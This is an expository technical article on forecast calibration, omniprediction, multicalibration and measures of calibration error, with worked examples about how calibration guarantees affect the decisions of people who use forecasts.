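Suppose half of the applicants to a college have studied music and half have studied art, independently. Applicants pass if they have studied exactly one of the two. Each model in the reference class uses only one of these facts, which alone does not help predict who will pass. A forecast of 50% for everyone is multicalibrated for the groups these models use, so it is an omnipredictor.

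Suppose we now raise the forecast to 100% for everyone who will pass and leave it at 50% for everyone else. Moving a forecast towards the truth never harms a user. For a user with two actions, the forecast can only cross their threshold from the wrong side to the right side, and every other user's loss is a sum of such two-action losses. The new predictor is therefore still an omnipredictor, but its average forecast is 75%, while only 50% of applicants pass.

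The college can't rely on these forecasts for its budget. If the course again costs 0.4 and is worth 1 to those who pass, the college recommends it to everyone and predicts an average gain of 0.35. The actual gain is 0.1, which no model in the reference class exceeds. But the gain would be 0.3 if the college treated forecasts of 50% as 0%. An omnipredictor can therefore give users inaccurate estimates of their losses, and users can sometimes do better by re-mapping its forecasts.

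Loss outcome indistinguishability is a stronger condition that prevents this. It requires that, for every loss function and every model, the difference between the model's loss and the forecast user's loss be the same under real and simulated outcomes. The forecast then also correctly predicts how much better the user will do than the model. The condition implies omniprediction because no model can have a lower loss than the user under simulated outcomes.

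Calibrated multiaccuracy implies this condition, by the two replacements in the proof above. Casacuberta and colleagues proved the converse for the forms of calibration and multiaccuracy that the losses in question need. They assume that the reference class includes every constant action and that one action is neutral, meaning its loss is the same whatever happens. For the college, advising an applicant against the course is neutral. Under the condition, replacing the outcomes doesn't change the difference between the forecast user's loss and any model's loss. If the model always takes the neutral action, its own loss doesn't change, so the user's loss doesn't either, which is the calibration step of the proof. Since the user's loss stays the same, every other model's loss must also stay the same, which is the multiaccuracy step.

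### When multicalibration is necessary

Swap omniprediction strengthens the benchmark by allowing a different loss function ℓᵥ and a different model cᵥ for each forecast value v. Averaged over all cases, the best responses must still do at least as well:

E[ℓᵥ(aᵥ(v), Y)] ≤ E[ℓᵥ(cᵥ(X), Y)] + ε, where v = f(X)

and aᵥ is the best-response rule for ℓᵥ. According to Casacuberta and colleagues, Gopalan, Kim and Reingold proved in 2023 that this is equivalent to multicalibration, apart from changes in the size of the tolerance.

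Multicalibration is sufficient because the argument for convex losses already applies to each forecast value separately. To see why it is necessary, suppose that members of a group G with a forecast of v have a rate of v + δ. Choose squared error as the loss and a model that reports v + δ for members of G and v for everyone else. Among the cases with forecast v, this model lowers the average squared error by δ² times the share of those cases that belong to G. For every other forecast value, choose a model that always reports that value, which leaves the error on those cases unchanged. The predictor then has a higher loss than the benchmark, provided the reference class contains these models.

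Ordinary omniprediction can miss this error because its benchmark uses the same model at every forecast value. A model that improves decisions in cases with forecast v may lose more in other cases than it gains in these. In the music and art example, the benchmark for swap omniprediction could recommend the course only to applicants with a forecast of 100%. This would gain 0.3 on average, so the predictor that gains 0.1 does not satisfy swap omniprediction.

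### When outcomes are numbers

The proof for yes-or-no outcomes uses the fact that the forecast probability determines the whole distribution. A mean does not determine the distribution of a numerical outcome, so a predictor can give the exact mean in every case and still not be an omnipredictor for all convex losses. Suppose a shop sells two products equally often, and demand for the first is always 40. Demand for the second is 0 on 60% of days and 100 on the rest, so its mean is also 40. If missed sales and unsold units each cost 1, a model that takes the product as input can set orders of 40 for the first and 0 for the second, for an average cost of 20. The best order based only on the forecast mean is 40 of each, for an average cost of 24.

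The forecaster therefore needs to predict enough numbers for users to compare the expected losses of their actions. How many are enough depends on the losses and the possible outcomes:

| Losses and outcomes | Numbers that are enough |
|---|---|
| Differences between actions are linear in the outcome, as with squared error | 1, the mean |
| Differences between actions are polynomials of degree d in the outcome | d, the means of Y, Y² and so on up to Yᵈ |
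| Any losses, with k possible outcomes | k − 1 probabilities |
| Losses that change by at most 1 per unit of outcome, with outcomes in a range of length R | R/ε, for an avoidable loss of at most ε |

The last row uses grid points ε apart and splits each outcome between the two nearest ones according to how close it is to each. If demand ranges from 0 to 100 and the grid points are 5 apart, a demand of 52 gets a weight of 60% at 50 and 40% at 55. The forecaster predicts the average weight at each of the 21 points, which takes only 20 numbers because the weights add up to 1. Using these weights in place of the full distribution changes the expected loss of any action by at most 2.5, so the action that looks best is at most 5 worse than the action that is actually best. This holds even if the losses aren't convex.

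The proof of omniprediction then works much as before, except that each loss is a weighted sum of the predicted quantities, with weights that depend on the action. Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction of each quantity to be right in every group, which adds only one set of tests per quantity. Calibration is the harder part, because it requires comparing cases that share the whole list of predictions.

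### How much data it takes

For yes-or-no outcomes, omniprediction needs less data than multicalibration. Learning a multicalibrated predictor takes about 1/ε³ cases. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim showed in 2025 that, for broad classes of losses, about 1/ε² cases multiplied by a measure of how complex the losses and models are is enough for omniprediction. Their method gives randomised forecasts, but Noarov and Roth obtained the same rate in 2026 with a predictor that always gives identical cases the same forecast.

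Omniprediction needs fewer cases because some errors can cancel. With n cases and 1/ε forecast values, the chance gaps between forecast and frequency add up to about √(1/(εn)), as in the previous section, so getting the total down to ε takes about 1/ε³ cases. But a user with two actions only needs the forecasts to be right on average above and below their threshold. Positive and negative gaps partly cancel in these averages, so the chance error is only about √(1/n), and about 1/ε² cases bring it down to ε. Noarov and Roth therefore test calibration only at each possible threshold, along with the multiaccuracy of the models.

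*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) proves lower bounds showing that calibrated multiaccuracy is harder to learn than omniprediction. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that this result depends on measuring calibration error by the sizes of the gaps. With the weaker threshold tests, learning calibration and multiaccuracy together takes no more data than learning omniprediction.

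The savings are harder to obtain with more than two classes, because users' losses are no longer sums of simple two-action losses. The method of Hu, Tian and Yang needs about k/ε^(k+1) cases for k classes, regardless of the number of features, when the models are linear and the losses are those of generalised linear models. An earlier method needed about 1/ε^(4k+2) cases and worked only for finite reference classes. With three classes and an error ε of 0.1, the new method needs about 30,000 cases and the earlier one about 10¹⁴, leaving out constants.

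Hu and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that any method that relies on calibration and multiaccuracy needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of classes. There are faster methods for calibrating many classes, but it isn't clear how to make their forecasts multiaccurate as well. Omniprediction requires neither condition, so a different approach might still need less data.

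Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, address the computing time needed to make forecasts one round at a time. In each round, their method uses a standard online learning algorithm to choose a test based on the errors so far. It then finds a randomized forecast whose expected error on that test is at most about zero, whatever the outcome. There is therefore almost no total error on the chosen tests. The learning algorithm guarantees that the total error on any fixed test is not much larger, so the forecasts come close to passing every test in the class. With suitable tests, this gives efficient omniprediction with several classes, as long as efficient online learning is possible for those tests.

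## How approximate calibration affects decisions

Any forecaster who learns from data ends up slightly miscalibrated, so users need to know how much a small error can cost them. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between forecast and frequency. If q(v) is how often the event happens among the cases with forecast v, then

ECE = E[ |f(X) − q(f(X))| ].

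*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which half of the forecasts are 40% and half are 60%. The event occurs 20% of the time when the forecast is 40% and 80% of the time when it is 60%. Each forecast differs from the observed frequency by 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.2.

### The most that a gap can cost

Take someone whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Let U(a, p) be the expected payoff of action a when the event has probability p. This is a weighted average of two payoffs, so it changes by at most as much as p does. Suppose the forecast is v and the frequency is q. Let a be the best response to v, and b the action that would be best at q. Then

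U(b, q) ≤ U(b, v) + |v − q| ≤ U(a, v) + |v − q| ≤ U(a, q) + 2|v − q|.

The outer steps move the probability from q to v and back, and the middle step holds because a is the best response to v. Acting on v instead of q therefore lowers the expected payoff by at most 2|v − q|. For anyone with payoffs in this range, the average loss over all forecasts is at most twice the ECE, a bound that goes back to Kleinberg and colleagues. The average payoff computed from the forecasts also differs from the true average by at most the ECE, since U(a, v) and U(a, q) differ by at most |v − q|.

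The factor of two can be necessary. Suppose the forecast is always 50% and the event happens 51% of the time. Someone who wins 1 for a correct guess, and guesses "yes" only when the forecast is above 50%, will always guess "no" and be right 49% of the time. Always guessing "yes" would make them right 51% of the time, so they lose 0.02 per guess on average, which is twice the ECE of 0.01.

An error of one percentage point reversed this person's action. As with the shop's packing machine, the reversal does little harm because the two actions are nearly equally good close to the threshold. Choosing the worse action raises this person's expected loss by 2|q − 0.5|, which is at most 2|v − q| because the threshold of 0.5 lies between v and q.

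### When miscalibration costs less

The same person loses nothing from the forecasts of 40% and 60%, because the true frequencies of 20% and 80% are on the same sides of the threshold. But someone who has to buy a ticket to guess could lose. Suppose a ticket costs 0.61 and pays 1 for a correct guess. According to the forecasts, the best guess is worth 0.60, so a person who trusts them never buys. Each ticket is actually worth 0.80, so this person misses a gain of 0.19 per ticket on average.

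To cover everyone at once, Hu and Wu define a decision-based calibration error, which they call calibration decision loss. It is the largest swap regret of any decision-maker who has payoffs between 0 and 1 and best-responds to the forecasts. In the example it is 0.2, which the buyer's missed gain approaches as the ticket price falls towards 0.60. The decision-based error is zero only if the predictor is perfectly calibrated, and it always satisfies

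ECE² ≤ decision-based error ≤ 2 × ECE.

The upper limit is the bound derived above. The lower limit comes from the case where someone must report a probability and their payoff is 1 minus the squared error. Their swap regret is the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the average gap.

An example from Gopalan and Hu comes close to the lower limit. Forecasts are spread evenly from 5% to 100%, and the true frequency is always 5 points below the forecast, so the ECE is 0.05. The person who guesses "yes" above 50% is wrong to do so only when the forecast is between 50% and 55%, which covers about 5.3% of cases. Each mistake loses 0.05 on average, so the total loss is 0.0026. No decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 loses more than this. A smaller error would reduce both the loss per mistake and the share of cases affected, which is why the total is close to the square of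 the error.

### Forecasts on either side of 50%

Errors harm decisions most when many forecasts lie close to one user's threshold. Suppose half of all projects will succeed. A forecaster gives a 49% chance to every project that will succeed and a 51% chance to every project that will fail. An investor who backs only projects with a forecast above 50% is always wrong and would always be right by doing the opposite. The decision-based error is 1, the highest possible value. Yet moving each forecast by one percentage point, to 50%, would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated.

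The distance to calibration is the smallest average change in the forecasts that makes them calibrated, which here is 0.01. A related measure, the smooth calibration error, is the largest value of

E[w(f(X)) (Y − f(X))]

over all weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and never change by more than the forecast does. If the weights could jump freely, the largest value would be the ECE. In the example, Y − f(X) is 0.51 for the successful projects and −0.51 for the failures. Weights of 1 and −1 give an ECE of 0.51. Smooth weights can differ by only 0.02 between forecasts of 49% and 51%, so the smooth error is 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.02 = 0.0051.

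The measures also give different answers when we swap the two forecasts, which is the version of the example that Gopalan and Hu use:

| Forecasts | ECE | Decision-based error | Smooth error | Distance to calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51% for successes, 49% for failures | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.0049 | about 0.01 |
| 49% for successes, 51% for failures | 0.51 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.01 |

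The investor is always right with the forecasts in the second row and always wrong with those in the third, but the decision-based error is the only error that differs much between the two rows. That error is still 0.49 in the second row because people like the ticket buyer would pass up nearly certain wins at a price of 0.52.

People usually estimate the ECE by sorting forecasts into bins, and the result can depend on the number of bins. With ten equal bins, the boundary at 50% separates the two forecasts in the third row, and the estimate is above 0.5. With eleven, both forecasts fall into the middle bin and the estimate is zero.

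The distance to calibration doesn't have this problem, but forecasts and outcomes alone may not determine it. Here is an example from Gopalan and Hu with numbers filled in:

| Share of cases | Forecast | Actual success rate | Changed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 62.5% | 0% | 50% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Half of the cases succeed under each of the two original forecasts. Someone who sees only forecasts and outcomes would have to change every forecast to 50%, an average change of 0.125. Someone who can tell the four groups apart needs to change the forecasts for only the middle two, an average change of 0.025. The smooth error depends only on forecasts and outcomes, and is within a factor of two of the smallest distance to calibration consistent with them.

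### Why the useful measures are hard to estimate

A small ECE or decision-based error protects everyone who best-responds to the forecasts, whereas a small smooth error doesn't protect the investor at all. But the smooth error is much easier to estimate, because chance errors at neighbouring forecasts average out.

The difficulty with the other two appears when a calibrated predictor's forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, so that no forecast ever appears twice. The observed frequency after each forecast is then either 0 or 1. Someone who reports probabilities and has squared error as their loss could lower their average loss on the sample by at least 1/9 by replacing each forecast with the outcome that followed it. The decision-based error computed from a sample of any size is therefore at least 1/9, although the true error is zero.

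*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a general conflict from this example. A measure that limits the swap regret of best responses for every distribution must also do so when we treat a sample as the whole population, so the measure can't shrink to zero on samples from this calibrated predictor.

A better estimator wouldn't make the decision-based error easier to estimate from data because, as in the earlier argument about forecasts over many classes, a badly miscalibrated predictor can produce data that look calibrated until a forecast repeats. When forecasts can take any value in a range, this happens even with yes-or-no outcomes.

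### Allowing fewer re-mappings

One solution is a weaker guarantee that compares the best response only with certain re-mappings of the forecasts. In 2025, Rossellini and others proposed the cutoff calibration error. For each interval of forecasts, the average error is multiplied by the interval's share of cases, and the cutoff error is the largest absolute value of these products. An estimate from T cases is typically within about 1/√T of the true value. Anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain at most twice the cutoff error from a re-mapping that never reverses the order of two forecasts.

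In the investor's case, the worst interval contains only one of the two forecasts, so the cutoff error is 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.255 and the limit is 0.51. The re-mapping can't reverse the forecasts, so at best it treats them alike, which makes half of the investor's decisions right. The loss under the restricted measure is therefore 0.5, but the investor could gain 1 by reversing the forecasts.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* determines which families of re-mappings allow the error to be estimated. Each re-mapping gives a yes-or-no rule for every threshold, based on whether the re-mapped forecast is above it. The error can be estimated if the family's rules have a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many forecasts they can sort in every possible way. Order-preserving re-mappings meet this condition because each of their rules splits the forecasts at a single point.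 So does a larger family, in which the forecasts re-mapped above any threshold form at most r separate intervals. Even r = 1 allows complete reversals, so measuring the error over that family would reveal the investor's full loss.

Requiring re-mappings to be smooth does not work, even if they can never change by more than the forecast does. Such a re-mapping can move very slightly above and below 50% as the forecast changes. A user with a threshold at 50% switches actions at each crossing, so these small movements can produce any pattern of actions. Requiring smoothness does work for the weights in the smooth calibration error, because a small change in a weight has only a small effect on the result.

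Bairaktari and colleagues object that choosing a family requires a hard-to-verify assumption about the predictor's errors. In their experiments, the cutoff error tracked swap regret well when the best re-mapping preserved the order of the forecasts, but not when it changed the order.

### Responding to a rounded forecast

Their own solution keeps all re-mappings but changes how users respond. Each user first rounds the forecast at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with probabilities chosen so that the rounded value equals the forecast on average. The user then takes the best response to the rounded value.

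Suppose the investor rounds forecasts to sixteenths. A forecast of 49% becomes 50% with probability 0.84 and 43.75% otherwise, while 51% becomes 50% with probability 0.84 and 56.25% otherwise. The investor still backs only projects above 50% and is now right 42% of the time. Reversing the decisions at 43.75% and 56.25% would raise this to 58%, so rounding has reduced the swap regret from 1 to 0.16.

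Bairaktari and colleagues round forecasts to a grid, which they make finer until the decision-based error of the rounded forecasts is about as large as the rounding step. Their measure of calibration, α, is roughly this error. Anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 who rounds forecasts this way has a swap regret of at most 4α. In the example, α is 0.075, so swap regret is at most 0.3.

This guarantee compares the investor only with people who see the rounded forecasts, so someone who studied the original forecasts could still be right every time. Accepting this limit seems reasonable when the last digits of a forecast are mostly noise, but here they contained all the information.

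Bairaktari and colleagues compare how accurately T cases can estimate each measure. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms:

| Measure | Who can rely on it | Estimation error | With 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-based error | anyone who best-responds | does not shrink | – |
| Cutoff error | anyone who best-responds, but only against order-preserving re-mappings | T^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
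| ECE of binned forecasts | anyone who responds to the binned forecast | T^(−1/3) | 0.05 |
| Square root of the smooth error | anyone who responds to a suitably blurred forecast | T^(−1/4) | 0.1 |
| Their measure | anyone who responds to the rounded forecast | T^(−1/2) | 0.01 |

The smooth error can be estimated to within about T^(−1/2), but a smooth error of ε may allow a swap regret of about √ε even for people who blur their forecasts. Blurring over a wider range makes their response more gradual, so the smooth error limits the regret more tightly, but they also act on forecasts further from the original. Balancing these two effects gives the square root.

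With m bins and T cases, rounding adds an error of about 1/m, and chance creates gaps of about √(m/T) between forecast and frequency. The ECE includes these gaps in full, so the best balance is again about T^(1/3) bins. In the decision-based error, the gaps matter only near a user's threshold, so they add about the square of their size, m/T, as in the example with evenly spread forecasts. The forecaster can therefore use about √T bins, which makes the rounding error and the error from the gaps both about T^(−1/2). Bairaktari and colleagues proved that no measure with this kind of guarantee can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

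### Forecasting one round at a time

The investor's problem arises again when an opponent chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance and make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The ECE is then at least 0.5. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random, so that the opponent knows only how likely each forecast is.

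The total error over T rounds then grows more slowly than T, but the rate depends on the measure. The last column again leaves out constants and logarithms:

| Total error | Best known guarantee | In a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | T^0.66294 | 9,500 |
| Decision-based error | √T log T | 1,000 |
| Swap regret for a median or other quantile | √T log T | 1,000 |
| Smooth error | √T | 1,000 |
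| Squared gap for a mean | about T^(1/3) | 100 |

Foster and Vohra proved a T^(2/3) guarantee for the ECE in 1998, and it remained the best known until Dagan and others improved it slightly in 2025. Their improvement relies on the misreporting mentioned earlier. Suppose the true chance is 51% in some rounds and the forecaster says 50%, so the event happens a little too often after that forecast. If the true chance is 48% in a later round, saying 50% again reduces the surplus.

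Dagan and others study this tactic as a game on a row of cells, each representing a narrow range of probabilities. One player points to an empty cell. The other may erase minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to the right, and then puts a plus or a minus in the cell. Each sign records the direction of an error the forecaster has built up, and erasing the sign corresponds to cancelling that error. The fewer signs the second player can leave in the row, the lower the calibration error a forecaster can guarantee.

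Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, found a better strategy for this game and the first explicit exponent below 2/3. Over a million rounds, it lowers the total only from 10,000 to about 9,500. Their proof shows that a suitable forecaster exists but doesn't give an efficient way to compute its forecasts. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, gives a polynomial-time algorithm that also beats T^(2/3), but its running time grows like T^3.5, or about 10²¹ steps for a million rounds. The best possible exponent is still unknown, but no method can guarantee a rate below T^0.54389.

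The decision-based error can grow more slowly than the best achievable ECE. Hu and Wu use about √T forecast values over T rounds. If the forecaster uses each value about √T times, chance produces gaps of about T^(−1/4) between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, and any decision-maker's loss per round is about the square of that. The total loss is then about √T, and Hu and Wu's general proof adds a logarithmic factor. The guarantee holds for all decision-makers with payoffs between 0 and 1, however many actions they have. No method can do much better, because even with fair coin tosses, always guessing the side that came up more often would have won about √T more rounds than guesses made in advance can be expected to win.

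The smooth error and the distance to calibration also have guarantees of √T. For a long time, the best lower bound for the smooth error was only T^(1/3), but *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves one that matches the guarantee. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra helped to develop the proof. The proof tracks the sum of the forecast errors and a second sum in which each error is weighted by how far the forecast is below 50%. If the outcomes are coin tosses, a forecaster can keep the first sum small by moving forecasts away from 50%, but this makes the second sum grow.

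For medians and other quantiles, Hu and colleagues improved the guarantee for swap regret from about T^(2/3) to √T log T. No fixed grid of forecasts works for every kind of demand. If a shop's daily demand is almost certain, a coarse grid makes every order slightly wrong, so the grid needs about √T values. If demand is close to a coin toss between two distant levels, chance may make the other level look better in hindsight for each value on the grid. These regrets add up to about √(mT) for m values, so the grid needs to be coarse. Hu and colleagues therefore use several grids at once, with a fine one for predictable outcomes and a coarse one for uncertain ones. For the median, coin tosses again show that √T is the best possible rate, apart from the logarithm.

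Squared error for a mean allows a faster rate because squaring shrinks small errors. If the forecaster uses a grid value n times, the gap due to chance is about 1/√n, and n times its square is about 1, whatever n is. With m grid values, chance therefore adds about m to the total, and rounding adds about T/m². The two are equal when m is T^(1/3), which makes the total about T^(1/3) as well. Other users may not get this rate. The average squared gap is about T^(−2/3), and someone with a sharp threshold may lose as much as the square root of that in each round, or about T^(2/3) in total.

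Squared error also allows a faster rate, log T, under U-calibration's weaker benchmark. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that existing methods still have a regret of about √T for this loss.

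## Acting on a partly calibrated forecast

People who use a forecast seldom decide how it is calibrated. Suppose a forecaster promises only that it rains as often as predicted on average over all days. The user must still decide how far to trust the forecast for any one day. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2026) propose that the user choose the decision rule with the lowest worst-case loss across all patterns of outcomes that the promise allows.

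### What a promise allows

Let q(v) be how often the event actually happens when the forecast is v. The user doesn't know q, but the promise restricts it. A promise is a list of tests h, each of which requires

E[h(f(X)) (q(f(X)) − f(X))] = 0.

If h is always 1, the forecasts must be right on average. If h is 1 for forecasts in a certain range and 0 elsewhere, they must be right on average within that range. The compatible set Q contains every function q that passes all the promised tests. With no tests, any q is possible. With every possible test, the only one left is q(v) = v, which is full calibration. The robust rule a(v) minimises

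max over q in Q of E[ℓ(a(f(X)), q(f(X)))],

where ℓ(a, p) is the expected loss of action a when the event has probability p.

Suppose a farmer can pay 250 to cover a crop that rain would otherwise damage by 1,000. Forecasts of 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% are equally common. A farmer who trusts them covers the crop when the forecast is 40% or 60%, and expects to lose (0 + 200 + 250 + 250)/4 = 175 a day. The promise determines whether that is wise:

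| Forecasts are right on average | Robust rule | Its worst-case loss | Worst-case loss from trusting the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| no promise | always cover | 250 | 625 |
| over all days | always cover | 250 | 425 |
| at 0%, over 20% and 40% together, and at 60% | cover at 20% or more | 187.5 | 275 |
| over 0% and 20% together, and over 40% and 60% together | trust the forecast | 175 | 175 |

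In the second row, it could rain on 60% of the days with each of the two lowest forecasts and never on the other days. The overall average would still be 30%, but the trusting farmer would leave the crop open on every rainy day.

When the promise concerns ranges of forecasts, the robust rule is to treat every forecast in a range as if it were the range's average. By a minimax theorem, we can derive this rule from the rain frequencies that would be worst for a farmer who knew them. At a frequency of p, that farmer would lose the smaller of 1,000p and 250. This loss rises with p and then stays flat, so its average over several frequencies is never higher than its value at the average frequency. The worst case is therefore that it rains equally often after every forecast in the range. In the third row, the forecasts of 20% and 40% average 30%, which is above the farmer's 25% threshold, so a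 farmer following the robust rule covers the crop after both.

In the third row, the robust rule departs from the forecast only here, because the range from 20% to 40% contains the farmer's threshold. When every forecast in a range leads to the same action, their average leads to that action too.

### When trust is the cautious choice

The guarantee in the last row is decision calibration for this farmer, because the forecasts are right on average over the days when the farmer takes each action. Kiyani and colleagues proved that decision calibration is enough to make trusting the forecast a robust rule, for any number of outcomes and actions.

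The proof has two steps. Decision calibration makes the predicted loss accurate, so a farmer who trusts the forecasts loses 175 regardless of how often each outcome follows a particular forecast. Any other rule loses at least 175 if every forecast is exactly right, which is compatible with decision calibration, because the best response to each forecast is then optimal. Both steps still hold when the forecasts pass additional tests, so a forecaster can serve several users at once by passing the tests for all their actions.

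As with the town council, someone with good records could still find a better rule. The last row's guarantee allows for the possibility that it never rains after a forecast of 40% and always rains after one of 60%. A farmer who covered the crop only at 60% would then lose 112.5 a day instead of 175. But if those two frequencies were swapped, the same rule would lose 362.5. Trusting the forecast is the best protection for a farmer who doesn't know which case holds.

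If each test may be off by up to ε, the worst-case loss from trusting the forecast is at most mLε higher than that of the best rule, where m is the number of actions and L is the most that any action's loss can change per unit of probability. For the farmer, an error of one percentage point makes this difference at most 2 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 20 a day. The theory assumes that users care only about their average loss, so it doesn't cover someone who would pay extra to avoid a very bad year.

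For other kinds of test, Kiyani and colleagues use convex optimisation to compute the worst-case frequency for each forecast, then recommend the best response to it. Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, shows that when several actions tie as best responses, it matters which one is chosen. Suppose someone whose forecast has no calibration guarantee may bet any amount up to 1, at even odds, on rain or on dry weather. The worst-case frequency is 50%, where every bet has an expected return of zero. A bet of 1 on rain could still lose 1 every time, if it never rains, while not betting loses nothing. Such ties may be common, because worst-case frequencies often fall exactly where the user would switch actions.

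### A promise that comes with training

Some promises come at no extra cost. If a model can rescale its own output and training has minimised its squared error, then no rescaling can reduce the error further. This implies

E[f(X) (Y − f(X))] = 0,

which is the test h(v) = v. Any model with a linear final layer passes it, including most neural networks for regression, if training has converged.

The test would not help the farmer much. It gives no weight to forecasts of 0% and little to those of 20%, so the forecasts could pass even if it rained on every day with either forecast. If the farmer knows only that the forecasts pass this test, the robust rule is to cover the crop every day.

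Kiyani and colleagues tried the test on two datasets, with a small neural network as the forecaster. In one, the user chose how much capacity to provide for a bicycle rental scheme, given a forecast of the day's riders. In the other, the user chose how much to invest in housing in a Californian district, given a forecast of house values. They measured average utility, so higher numbers are better:

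| Outcomes | Bicycles: trusting | Bicycles: robust | Housing: trusting | Housing: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the trusting rule | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Worst case for the robust rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |

For bicycles, the cautious rule does 0.011 worse than the trusting rule on ordinary data and 0.019 better in the trusting rule's worst case. A user would therefore need to give that worst case a probability of at least 37% to prefer the cautious rule. For housing, the figure is 45%. Kiyani and colleagues computed the worst cases, so the experiment doesn't measure how often anything like them occurs.

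### Knowing more than the forecaster

So far the user has seen only the forecast, but a doctor also sees the patient. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 40% risk of a disease, and 40% of them have it. Treating a patient incurs a loss of 0.5 and leaving the disease untreated incurs a loss of 1, so a doctor who trusts the model treats nobody and loses 0.4 per patient on average. Half of the patients seem confused, which isn't among the model's inputs. If 70% of the confused patients and 10% of the others are ill, treating only the confused ones reduces the average loss to 0.3. But if those two rates are reversed, the same policy raises it to 0.6.

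The model is calibrated in both cases, so the doctor can't learn from its calibration what confusion means. A doctor who had no idea would minimise the worst-case loss by following the model. But doctors usually have some idea, and they can then do better than follow the model.

Multicalibration for confused patients and for the others would restore the guarantee, but only if someone records the doctor's observation and gives it to the model. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of patient has to give both the same forecast, which can't be right for both.

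Jessica Hullman, who studies how people make decisions with models, argues on a statistics blog that the usual claim for calibration is nearly a tautology, because it assumes that the decision-maker sees only the forecast and then concludes that they should follow it. If doctors saw only the forecast, she notes, hospitals could automate the decision. Hospitals keep a doctor involved partly because the doctor may notice something missing from the model or recognise that its assumptions no longer hold. They often check calibration before they introduce a model and rarely afterwards. Hullman also cites Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, who showed that someone with extra information can't always find the best policy from calibrated forecasts. She leaves open whether experts have as much information beyond what is in the model as people tend to assume.

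Her other objection concerns responsibility for single decisions. A doctor accused of negligence has to show that the decision was reasonable for that patient, but calibration describes groups. Calibrated models can give the same patient different risks, as the two hospital models did in an earlier section. Conditional calibration would narrow these disagreements, but it wouldn't determine one correct risk for each patient.

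### When the stakes change from case to case

Information can also matter because it changes how much the user gains or loses from each outcome. Suppose a trader works at the beach on half of all days and in a covered market on the rest. The beach brings in 100 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one, and the market does the opposite. The forecast chance of rain is always 50%, so the trader expects to earn 50 a day. If it rains on 70% of beach days and 30% of market days, the forecast is calibrated, but the trader earns only 30 a day on average. The forecast is too low on beach days and too high on market days, so its errors cancel over all days. Both errors make the trader overestimate income, though, because rain reduces earnings at the beach and increases them at the market.

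Preciado's test weights each forecast error by r(H), the amount by which the outcome changes the value of the chosen plan in situation H:

E[r(H) (Y − f(X))] = 0.

For the trader, r is −100 at the beach and 100 in the market. The average is 0.5 × (−100) × 0.2 + 0.5 × 100 × (−0.2) = −20, which equals the shortfall in income.

Preciado developed the weighted test for predictive controllers, which use forecasts to plan several steps ahead. The effect of a gust of wind depends on the controller's current position, speed and chosen plan, and a check that groups cases only by forecast can miss this dependence. If the forecast passes the weighted test, the predicted value of the chosen plan is right on average, and following the forecast minimises the worst-case loss by the same argument as for the farmer.

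A better plan may exist even when the forecast passes the test. Suppose a controller chooses a number a between −1 and 1 to maximise ap − a²/2, where p is the quantity being forecast. If the forecast is 0, the controller chooses a = 0. The plan's value is then 0 whatever p turns out to be, so the forecast passes the test. But if p is actually 1, choosing a = 1 would have gained 0.5.

In one simulation, a controller had to keep an object near a target position by committing to six moves in advance, in one of two possible winds. Preciado made the forecasts exactly calibrated at each forecast value, but gave them errors that followed the plan's sensitivity to the wind. He fitted three corrections to 10,000 simulated episodes and compared six ways of planning:

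| Basis of the plan | Expected cost | Chance of passing a position limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 2.8245 | 5.8% |
| Correction for each forecast value | 2.8247 | 5.9% |
| Correction for each forecast value and operating regime | 2.8241 | 5.8% |
| Correction for each forecast value and sensitivity | 2.8212 | 6.1% |
| True wind probabilities | 2.8210 | 5.9% |
| Worse of the two winds, ignoring the forecast | 3.1387 | 4.4% |

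The sensitivity correction removed 93% of the avoidable cost, but only about 0.1% of the cost was avoidable. With the correction, the object also passed the limit slightly more often, although when Preciado repeated the fitting, it sometimes passed the limit less often. Ignoring the forecast and planning for the worse wind was safer but cost 11% more.

The errors in that simulation were exactly the kind the sensitivity correction could remove, so Preciado also trained a forecaster whose errors arose naturally because its model was too simple. For this forecaster, the sensitivity correction lowered the expected cost by 2.6%, while an ordinary correction of the same size, based only on the situation, lowered it by 3.2%. The ordinary correction did better in all 200 repetitions. Weighting errors by their consequences seems more useful for checking a controller's forecasts than for improving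 them.

One such check tests whether a forecast will stay reliable when some situations become more common. Suppose it rains on 60% of days at both the beach and the market. The trader earns 40 at the beach and 60 at the market, so splitting days equally between them gives an average of 50, as predicted. If the trader then spends 80% of days at the beach, the average falls to 44. Testing the forecast separately in each place would have revealed the problem in advance.

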